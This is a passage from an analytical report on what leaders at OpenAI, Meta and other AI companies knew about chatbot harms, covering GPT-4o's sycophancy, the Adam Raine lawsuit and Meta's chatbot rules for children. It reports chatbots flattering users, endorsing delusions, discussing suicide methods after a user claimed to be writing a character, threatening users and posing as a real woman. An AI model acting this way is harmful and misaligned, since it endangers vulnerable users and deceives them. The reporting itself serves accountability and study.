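Other leaders were more cautious in public. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the journalist Billy Perrigo in an interview published in January 2023, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Mustafa Suleyman, then running Microsoft's consumer AI business, warned in an August 2025 essay that chatbots that seem conscious could draw users into delusions and unhealthy attachments. Such warnings make it harder for other executives to say that nobody in the industry could have foreseen these harms.

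### Warnings about human extinction

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

In 2015, Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Florida's complaint quotes this remark under a heading which asserts that OpenAI and Altman know ChatGPT's dangers, but the remark can't show what he knew about ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. People who hear such warnings often conclude that AI executives have already confessed to endangering their customers, and the complaint encourages that conclusion.

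Even a recent extinction warning would do little to prove that AI executives knowingly accept harm to users. Such warnings are mostly about future systems that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and the remedies include testing for those abilities and limiting training. A chatbot that tells an ill man his pills are poison has a different fault and needs a different remedy. An executive could warn of extinction without knowing about that fault.

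Worrying about extinction may have distracted leaders from risks to their users. When Anderson asked Altman about the big risks, he named biological terrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control over self-improving AI. He put most other worries down to disinformation or "models saying things that they don't like". He did not mention users who become dependent or deluded, although OpenAI and MIT had just published their studies of dependence. Six months later his emphasis had changed. The introduction to his October 2025 interview with Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, says he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI seizing power on purpose.

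Florida has better evidence than the 2015 remark. Its complaint also quotes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". That warning describes a way in which a product OpenAI was selling could fail.

Leaders' extinction warnings are more relevant when a lawsuit is about catastrophe, because they address the danger in dispute, though they don't show how probable it is. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the company that now makes Grok, from developing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely partly on the companies' acknowledgments that AI could destroy humanity. They accuse the companies of "knowingly building" technology with catastrophic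 risks, in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

### Learning from real use

Altman made his remark at TED in defence of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning about their risks from real use. This works best for rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million. Testers would have to run about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer once. If 800 million users each have one conversation a week, they will see more than 100 on the first day. Testers also struggle to imitate someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. Zuckerberg told Patel that there are many questions "that you only can really answer as you start seeing the behaviors".

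But about 800 users would get the dangerous answer in the first week, and they never agreed to be test subjects. In a drug trial, the volunteers know they are taking part, doctors watch them, and more people join only after small groups have taken the drug safely. An AI company could copy much of this. If it gave the new version to 1% of its users and told them so, those users would still run into the fault about eight times a week. Iterative deployment is therefore a good argument for releasing slowly and watching closely. It gives little support for releasing a new version to everybody at once, and none for releasing a fault that an ordinary test would have found.

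The company also has to notice the harm and act on it. Altman told Anderson that OpenAI had loosened its limits on offensive images because users wanted that and "we couldn't point to real world harm". Loosening limits when no harm has been found may be sensible for images that offend people, but it would be a terrible rule for conversations about suicide, because the company seldom learns the outcome.

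OpenAI has applied some lessons, often late. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and a month after the Raine family sued. In February 2026 it said that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact. The weakness that Altman described to Carlson proved harder to remove, and Transluce's tests still found it in newer models almost a year later. OpenAI can fairly answer that its models have improved a great deal, and that a chatbot that refused all dark fiction would fail many novelists. But it can't claim to need more real use to discover a fault that its chief executive has already described in a broadcast interview.

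### Benefits and losses

If a product helps hundreds of millions of people, withholding it does harm too, although nobody can identify the people harmed. OpenAI's February update mentions people who use ChatGPT to learn new skills or find their way through a complicated health system. Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about lives ChatGPT has saved. Few people blame the makers of kitchen knives for killings, and Altman compared himself to them when Carlson asked whether he was comfortable with his technology being used to kill. He said that if he made kitchen knives, he would know that they would "kill some number of people per year".

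Anyone can see that a knife is sharp, but a user being flattered by a chatbot may not realize that anything is wrong. A knife maker also can't alter a knife after selling it, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone overnight.

The larger problem is that adding up all the benefits usually makes the wrong comparison. In most of these disputes, OpenAI is choosing between ChatGPT with a particular fault and ChatGPT without it, so only the benefits that would be lost by fixing the fault should count. Similarly, the Pinto's usefulness to the many people who drove it to work did not justify leaving out about $9 worth of protection for its fuel tank.

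The people who benefit from ChatGPT may not be the ones it harms. A student who gets free tutoring from it loses nothing when it makes another user's delusions worse, and some of the people harmed may never have used it. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT answered questions from the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, including how to operate his gun. The suit describes two shootings, and Action News Jax reports that OpenAI responded by saying its models repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support. Whatever the court decides, the people who died had no chance to weigh ChatGPT's benefits against its risks.

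Defenders can point out that cars and vaccines also help many people a little and hurt a few badly, and that we accept both. But we usually make somebody compensate those few, through insurance, strict liability or a public fund. So although the total benefit is a good argument for selling a product, it does little to justify refusing to pay people whom the product has been shown to injure.

### Letting adults choose

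Altman told Carlson that he likes to "treat our adult users like adults". Zuckerberg went further, telling Patel that when users find something really valuable and you think it's bad, most of the time "they're right and you're wrong". These arguments have a lot of merit. A man who talks to an AI friend every night may have nobody else to talk to, and he knows better than any engineer whether his evenings have improved. Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about 15. We let adults take risks such as boxing, drinking and climbing mountains. A chatbot that lectured its users or reported them to the police would also hurt some of them.

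Patel doubted that people who spend hours on the video app TikTok would say they were happy about it. Justin McLeod, then chief executive of the dating app Hinge, made a similar objection to AI friends. He compared them to fatty food, according to Fortune (2025). People often regret things they do a lot, so heavy use is poor evidence that a product is good for them.

To choose a risk, users also have to know about it. A sycophantic chatbot misleads its user about what he needs to know to judge the risk, for instance by telling him that his delusion is a discovery. Someone having a psychotic episode would struggle to weigh the risk even after a warning. Florida alleges that several advertisements for ChatGPT do not mention that it can be wrong.

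Minors are the clearest exception, and Altman accepts it. He told Carlson that underage users should have less freedom, but OpenAI can restrict them only if it knows which users are minors. According to Florida's complaint, the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and children need not link their accounts to a parent's. OpenAI had announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Shazeer never presented Character.AI as a product for adults to use at their own risk, and Fortune (2023) reported that its users skewed young. He told the magazine that he liked to joke, "We're going to replace your mom," and quickly added that he didn't want to replace anybody's mom.

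Checking ages and watching for fragile users both reduce privacy, which Altman also promises to protect. The conflict is real, and adults in an ordinary state of mind have good reason to object if a company resolves it by treating them all as patients. But their right to choose is a weak defense in a lawsuit over a teenager or a person in crisis.

### The less careful rival

If a careful company holds back, its users may move to a careless one and come to more harm there. The careful company also loses money, researchers and influence over how the industry behaves. Altman made a version of this argument at TED, saying that people who approach AI with fear will lose out to others who use it. The argument also helps explain OpenAI's structure. Altman testified in May 2026 that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put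 AI trust on trial* (2026).

One weakness is that every company can say this about the others. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI began as a non-profit so that companies like Google would not have sole control of AI's future. Amodei later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI, so an effort to keep one company from dominating AI ended with several companies racing each other. Fortune (2026) quotes the judge in Musk's lawsuit, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, telling his lawyers that their client, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, so they can't all be right that users are safest with them. Altman told Anderson, "I think all of the efforts care a lot about AI safety," which leaves it unclear who the careless rival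 is.

The argument also depends on numbers that nobody offers. Suppose a chatbot injures 1,000 users a year, and a fix would halve that but annoy some users into leaving for a rival chatbot twice as dangerous as the unfixed one. If 10% leave, 450 of the remaining users and 200 of those who left are injured, for a total of 650. The fix would increase total injuries only if more than a third of users left. That could happen with a very restrictive chatbot, but it seems unlikely with one that has only stopped endorsing delusions.

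Sometimes the rival is the more careful company. Google's caution created the opening for Shazeer's startup, Character.AI. Shazeer had built a chatbot at Google that was popular with the staff, and he told Wang that he left because large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun. He told TIME that a startup "can move faster".

A company that believed the argument would want an agreement or a law that slowed everyone down together. When Anderson asked Altman whether he would attend a small summit to agree on safety lines for the whole world, Altman answered that he was "much more interested" in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted. Swenson reports that by November 2026 some chief executives had called for slower development. But few fixes for chatbots need to wait for a collective slowdown, because a company can test its own product for sycophancy without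 its rivals' agreement.

### Candour, marketing or legal positioning

When an AI executive talks about risk, people tend to take it as honesty, advertising or preparation for court. We would expect the executive's other statements and actions to differ depending on which it is.

Candid executives would say the same things in private as in public, name particular faults before journalists or plaintiffs do, and sometimes delay a product because of those faults. Altman's interview with Carlson partly fits this description. A cautious lawyer would have cut his mention of kitchen knives, his invitation to hold him accountable and his admission that ChatGPT probably hadn't saved the lives of users who killed themselves. But the Raine family had already sued by then, so he was not the first to raise the subject.

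If executives talk about risk as a form of marketing, we would expect them to stress dangers that make the product sound powerful and say little about faults that would put customers off. We would also expect them to talk about risk most when they are launching products or raising money. Extinction warnings fit this explanation well, because only an extremely powerful technology could wipe out humanity. But executives may also give these warnings because they believe them, and Altman was writing about the danger in 2015, long before he had a chatbot to sell. Shazeer's talk of speed was plainly a sales pitch, but it played down the risk.

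If executives choose their words to limit legal liability, we would expect them to admit risk in general terms, stress how hard the problem is and how fragile some users are, and avoid saying that the product caused an injury. We would also expect them to be more careful after a lawsuit. Altman's reply to Musk in January 2026 fits this pattern closely, although an honest person who was unsure what had caused the deaths might have written the same thing. The extinction warnings don't fit, since the plaintiffs in San Francisco have drawn some of their best material from them.

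Only the companies' internal records can settle which reading is right. If Altman was candid at TED, his messages from that spring should show him asking what OpenAI had learned from users in distress and what it had changed as a result. Messages showing that he knew of a serious fault and chose not to mention it publicly would suggest concealment.

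## What did OpenAI's leaders know about the risks of GPT-4o?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and some version of it was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. A lot is now public about what happened in between, because OpenAI published its own account of one bad release, more than 40 current and former employees talked to the New York Times, and a bereaved family included their son's conversations in a lawsuit. There is only weak evidence that Altman knew GPT-4o was dangerous to vulnerable users when he launched it. There is much better evidence that, after April 2025, OpenAI kept offering a version it knew was sycophantic.

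### Warnings before the launch

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI already let other companies build products on its language model. One of these products was Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how this alarmed Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI. When she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about Replika in memos and on Slack. Some thought its use of the model was too risky, and others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

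Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking on the record about tests she had run herself, so her remark is good evidence that some OpenAI staff saw the danger early. But she had tested an older model that people were using through another company's app, and we can't tell from her remark which executives read the memos.

OpenAI was slow to study how its models affected users emotionally. In 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him, which started another discussion inside OpenAI about models that manipulate people. In 2024 outside testers tried a new, more human-sounding voice for ChatGPT, and some of them told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI began its first study of users' emotional attachment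 to ChatGPT, with MIT, only after that. Its leaders can therefore say they had little data on emotional harm when GPT-4o came out, though they had had four years to collect it.

### The May 2024 launch

The most serious charge against Altman personally is about GPT-4o's launch. Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that October, they allege that Altman learned Google would unveil a new model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before. They say this forced OpenAI to squeeze months of planned safety testing into one week, and that when safety staff demanded more time, Altman "personally overruled them". If the Raines prove this, they will have shown that safety staff warned Altman and that he put speed first.

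The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the testing team, who gave the company's side, also anonymously, admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

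The article doesn't say how long the tests should have taken, so it doesn't support the claim about "months". It also doesn't say that Altman overruled anyone. The Florida Attorney General repeated the allegation in June 2026 in almost the same words as the Raines, and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated it the same month. The later plaintiffs may have copied it, so three complaints are not much better evidence than one. The Raines' lawyers may have a source they haven't revealed, but so far this is only an allegation.

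In OpenAI's reply, the testing team's representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests. He had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. The team rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

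The rush probably mattered less to users like Adam Raine than the lawsuits suggest, because these tests looked for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Three more months of them would not have shown whether GPT-4o would flatter a depressed teenager. More general testing might have, and the Raines say the safety staff wanted this. But OpenAI also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so the model people used in spring 2025 was different from the one the team had rushed to test.

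Two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of the launch. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to the Carrier complaint, Altman answered, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." His answer admits that OpenAI's safety work fell short, but it doesn't address ChatGPT's effect on its users, since Leike's team worked on keeping control of much more powerful AI. Florida blames both departures on the rushed review, which is doubtful in Sutskever's case because he had helped to remove Altman in November 2023 and had stayed away from the company since Altman's return.

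In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She did not believe him, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Florida's complaint describes a very similar incident in 2023, so the model was probably not GPT-4o. Her testimony makes it easier to believe that Altman would disregard a safety check, but it isn't evidence that he did so in May 2024.

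### March and April 2025

The first warning known to have reached Altman himself came in March 2025, when he and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed this to Hill and Valentino-DeVries and said the emails had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

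Kwon's statement is a first-hand admission by a senior executive. However, the people who wrote to Altman were delighted with ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have had to infer that a user who was thankful for the secrets of the universe might be ill. It was badly placed to do so because its investigators searched users' conversations for fraud, foreign propaganda and child abuse material, but not yet for suicidal thoughts or psychological distress.

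Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing another update to GPT-4o under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions, and the ones that scored best for intelligence and safety went into an A/B test with real users. Four employees said that a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new version and judge how it feels, which they call a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH, and one member said HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April, and Altman announced the update had "improved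 both intelligence and personality".

Users noticed the flattery at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their reports. ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

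### What OpenAI said it had missed

A week after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had probably helped make the model more agreeable. The model had done well in standard tests and an A/B test, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the signals from users were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

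The account establishes that OpenAI had a warning, could have held HH back, and released it because users liked it. The important disagreement is over how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But a team set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, which means it had identified the problem by name. Both versions could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, or if the channel was busiest after the release. The messages in the channel are dated, so they would settle the question.

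In its post, OpenAI also says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and had been researching emotional reliance without making it part of the checks before release. The omission is hard to excuse because a researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own published rules for its models' behavior, the Model Spec, told the models not to be sycophantic.

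OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had effectively acknowledged this when he posted on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. So GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months.

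In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was also changing its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from flattery. These changes may have made GPT-4o safer over the summer. Outsiders can't tell how much they helped because, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had not published technical details or arranged independent checks as of July 2025.

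### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have contributed to his death. He had been talking to earlier versions of GPT-4o since September 2024, including GG in his last days. If the Raines are right about what happened to their son, GPT-4o had been dangerous for months before HH.

According to his parents' complaint, Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework. In December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it and had told it about several suicide attempts. ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources, but it also discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note. When he said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. At one point it held back, but it gave him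 what he wanted after he said he was working on a character. ChatGPT had in effect given him this excuse earlier, by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. Altman described the same loophole to Tucker Carlson five months later.

The quotations come from Adam's chat logs, so they are much stronger evidence than the rest of the complaint. But his parents' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and where ChatGPT at first resisted a question, they summarise its answer in a few words. The full logs would show how often it urged him to get help.

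The Raines also allege that OpenAI knew about Adam in particular. They say the company's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. If the software was producing these scores at the time, OpenAI had the information it needed to see that he was in danger. But if no employee was looking for users in distress, quite possibly no one at OpenAI had heard of him. The software was also unreliable. It gave the last photograph he sent, which would have alarmed any adult, a self-harm score of 0%.

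### The rules on suicide

The Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, TIME (2025) reported. They now argue that OpenAI deliberately removed a protection. From 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to help users in distress "feel heard and understood", point them to support and crisis services, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

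The passage the Raines quote from the 2022 rule is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that they describe, and the later rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. There is also a good reason for the model to keep talking, because someone who confides that he wants to die and gets back only "I can't answer that" may not confide in anyone else. So the change of wording alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was putting engagement ahead of safety. The Raines point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT soared after the February change, but his growing desperation in those weeks could explain the increase just as well.

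The new rule was much more dangerous because ChatGPT's safeguards wore down as a conversation went on. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give a harmful answer after many messages.

In test results published that month, GPT-4o passed every time when OpenAI asked it single harmful questions about self-harm instructions. It passed only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. The test doesn't measure how often GPT-4o fails with real users, but it shows that the perfect score had given false reassurance. OpenAI should have tested long conversations from the start, because its customers talk to ChatGPT for hours.

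A lot depends on when OpenAI found out that the safeguards weakened, and its post said only that it had "learned over time". If executives already knew this when they told the model never to quit a conversation about suicide, the Raines have a very strong case for conscious disregard. If OpenAI found out in the summer of 2025 while testing GPT-5, the failure looks more like negligence. The Raines don't seem to know when OpenAI found out, because they allege that it was either before the launch or in the months afterwards.

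### GPT-5 and the return of the friendly chatbot

By June 2025 OpenAI was working seriously on the problem. That month Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a talk to staff about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study also found a significant improvement.

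The change to GPT-5, a safer model, is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a company that cared only about usage would not have made it. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. In October, Turley told staff in a memo that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange" over competition.

OpenAI soon made ChatGPT warmer again. On 14 October 2025, Altman posted that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care for mental health. He wrote that it could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". ChatGPT would act like a friend if users wanted it to, and "not because we are usage-maxxing". From December, verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations, which reversed the position OpenAI had taken after the Replika debate.

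The fall in bad responses that OpenAI reported that month supports Altman's post if by "mitigate" he meant "reduce", but its count of users in distress doesn't support him if he meant that the problem was over. OpenAI made that count after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o and has not published one for the months when GPT-4o was the default. Altman had also written that serious problems affected "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

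OpenAI also kept offering GPT-4o to people who preferred it. The Raines complained in October 2025 that the company had not withdrawn the model or stopped minors from using it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after releasing a safer replacement.

### How the five claims stand

OpenAI's leaders knew that some users would come to harm. The February 2025 Model Spec warned that the assistant might cause harm just by following instructions, and gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example. This foresight was unusually precise, although OpenAI wrote the warning to tell the model to be careful.

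There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had specific warnings about GPT-4o's risks from spring 2025 onwards. Altman had the emails in March, and the company had its testers' doubts in April. It isn't known whether those doubts reached Altman before he announced HH. Florida alleges that he personally chooses which ChatGPT features go ahead, but OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, and the technologists at Georgetown listed who approved the release as an open question. By 2 May the company could not claim to be unaware of the risks, because it had published a post connecting sycophancy with risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

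**Available remedy.** The remedy for HH was easy, since OpenAI could have kept the version it already had. The remedy for GG is less clear. OpenAI could have gone back to an even earlier version, but Adam Raine's conversations suggest that earlier versions were dangerous too. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have had ChatGPT stop during long conversations about suicide, as it does when someone asks for the text of a copyrighted book. This is technically simple, but it might have left some users with nobody to talk to. Alerting a parent or a trained person would probably have been better, and OpenAI introduced alerts for parents only after the Raines sued. Once GPT-5 was out, OpenAI could also have withdrawn GPT-4o much sooner, though this would have upset the people who were attached to it.

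OpenAI has admitted to one trade-off, which was giving users' approval of HH more weight than its testers' doubts. It reversed that decision within days, and people who had knowingly chosen to sacrifice their customers would probably not have moved so fast. Keeping GG looks worse. OpenAI had just learned how harmful flattery could be, and its chief executive had said that the recent updates were too sycophantic, but it kept this one because it improved maths and coding.

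In Altman's defence, he used the word "annoying", which suggests he thought of sycophancy as an irritation more than a danger. To show conscious disregard, a plaintiff would have to prove that he or another senior executive thought GG would probably injure people. With so many users, even a small rate of harm made some injuries very likely, and the company had read its users' stories about medication and voices. A jury could reasonably conclude that its leaders understood that injuries were very likely. It could also conclude that they believed they had removed the dangerous version and were quickly fixing the remaining problems.

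Some plaintiffs claim that the flattery was deliberate. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In response, a spokesman cited parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The known facts about HH better fit OpenAI's explanation that the flattery was a side effect of training on users' ratings. But the company noticed that the flattery made people come back, and it tolerated some of it.

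The evidence that OpenAI concealed the risks is mixed. It published its account of HH almost four months before the Raines sued, so they are wrong to say that it failed to acknowledge the safety problems until then. But the account contained a misleading reassurance. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses", GG, without mentioning that Altman had criticised recent updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but a user who had been hurt by flattery would have wanted to know that it was still a problem. OpenAI also didn't tell the public that its safeguards weakened in long conversations until the day it was sued over a boy who had been having such conversations for months.

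## What do the records of Meta, xAI and Character.AI show?

OpenAI's flattering update was a side effect of training that some of its staff noticed before release. Meta's staff went further and wrote that the company's chatbots could have romantic conversations with children. xAI loosened its limits on sexual images, and took more than ten days to add new technical barriers after learning that people were using its chatbot to undress strangers in images. Character.AI's founders left Google, which had held back their chatbot, and offered a similar one to teenagers. Meta's record contains the most damaging document, but xAI's is the strongest evidence that a company kept a product running while knowing of a particular harm.

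### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors which answers to accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also praise a child's looks, and one approved example was addressed to an eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

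Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children only after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that those policies prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently.

The passage on children set out how far a chatbot could go and gave an example of what would be too far, which is hard to do by accident. The document also recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. A document that long may well contain mistakes, and this one stated that the answers it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But if the passage on children was an error, all of those people missed it or let it stand.

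None of this shows that Mark Zuckerberg approved the rules. Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of them and said he intended to find out "who approved these policies" (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Even if someone else approved them, that person's identity could matter in court, because someone who sets the rules for all of a company's chatbots may well count as a managing agent under California's test.

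Journalists had already found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, so the chatbots did behave in ways the rules allowed. But the written permission doesn't show how many children had such conversations or what happened to them afterwards, and nobody outside Meta has a count.

### Zuckerberg's part in the decisions

Most of the evidence about Zuckerberg himself comes from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta, which the state later won and which Fortune (2026) calls a $900 million case. A court filing in January 2026 disclosed internal messages about the chatbots. A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 recorded Zuckerberg's view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, a copy of Reuters' report, includes these quotations, but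 its headline wrongly attributes the state's accusation to the court. Stone pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg saying that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users.

Stone's point is a good answer to the charge that Zuckerberg wanted chatbots to have explicit sexual conversations with children, but a weaker one on romance. According to Storyboard18, messages from March 2024 mention staff working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be able to use. A company could forbid explicit talk with minors and still allow romantic talk, as the standards roughly did.

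The most serious evidence against Zuckerberg is about parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but the AI group's leaders had resisted, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Employees also wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls. If that is right, he knew of a practical remedy and declined it. But these are employees' accounts of his decision, so they have the same weakness as Harley Copp's testimony about what a Ford vice-president had admitted.

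Reuters separately reported that in 2024 he had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. According to Common Dreams, Reuters cited two unnamed people, and Meta had no comment. The report suggests that he was willing to give up some safety for a livelier product. But letting parents turn the chatbots off would not have made them boring for anyone else, so the complaint doesn't fully explain why he would have refused to allow it.

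Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned inside the company that sexualised conversations could become the main use of the chatbots among teenagers and cause a public backlash. Senator Edward Markey had urged Zuckerberg in September 2023 to keep minors away from the chatbots altogether. Clegg's warning is harder to discount than Markey's letter, which reported no test of the product, because Clegg was one of Meta's most senior executives and predicted the specific problem that the standards then allowed. It isn't known whether Zuckerberg read Clegg's warning.

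Meta has since done most of what its critics asked. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with its AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready. These changes make it hard to argue that parental controls were impractical in 2024.

Zuckerberg's preference for giving adults more freedom can also harm them. Hendrix (2025), in *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a man with a cognitive impairment who believed that a flirtatious Meta chatbot was a real woman. It invited him to "her apartment" and gave him an address, and he fell on the way and died of his injuries. The chatbot didn't directly cause his fall, but the right to choose a risk is no defence here, because he didn't know what he was choosing. Meta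 could have forbidden its chatbots to claim to be human or to invite people to meet them, which would have restricted other adults very little.

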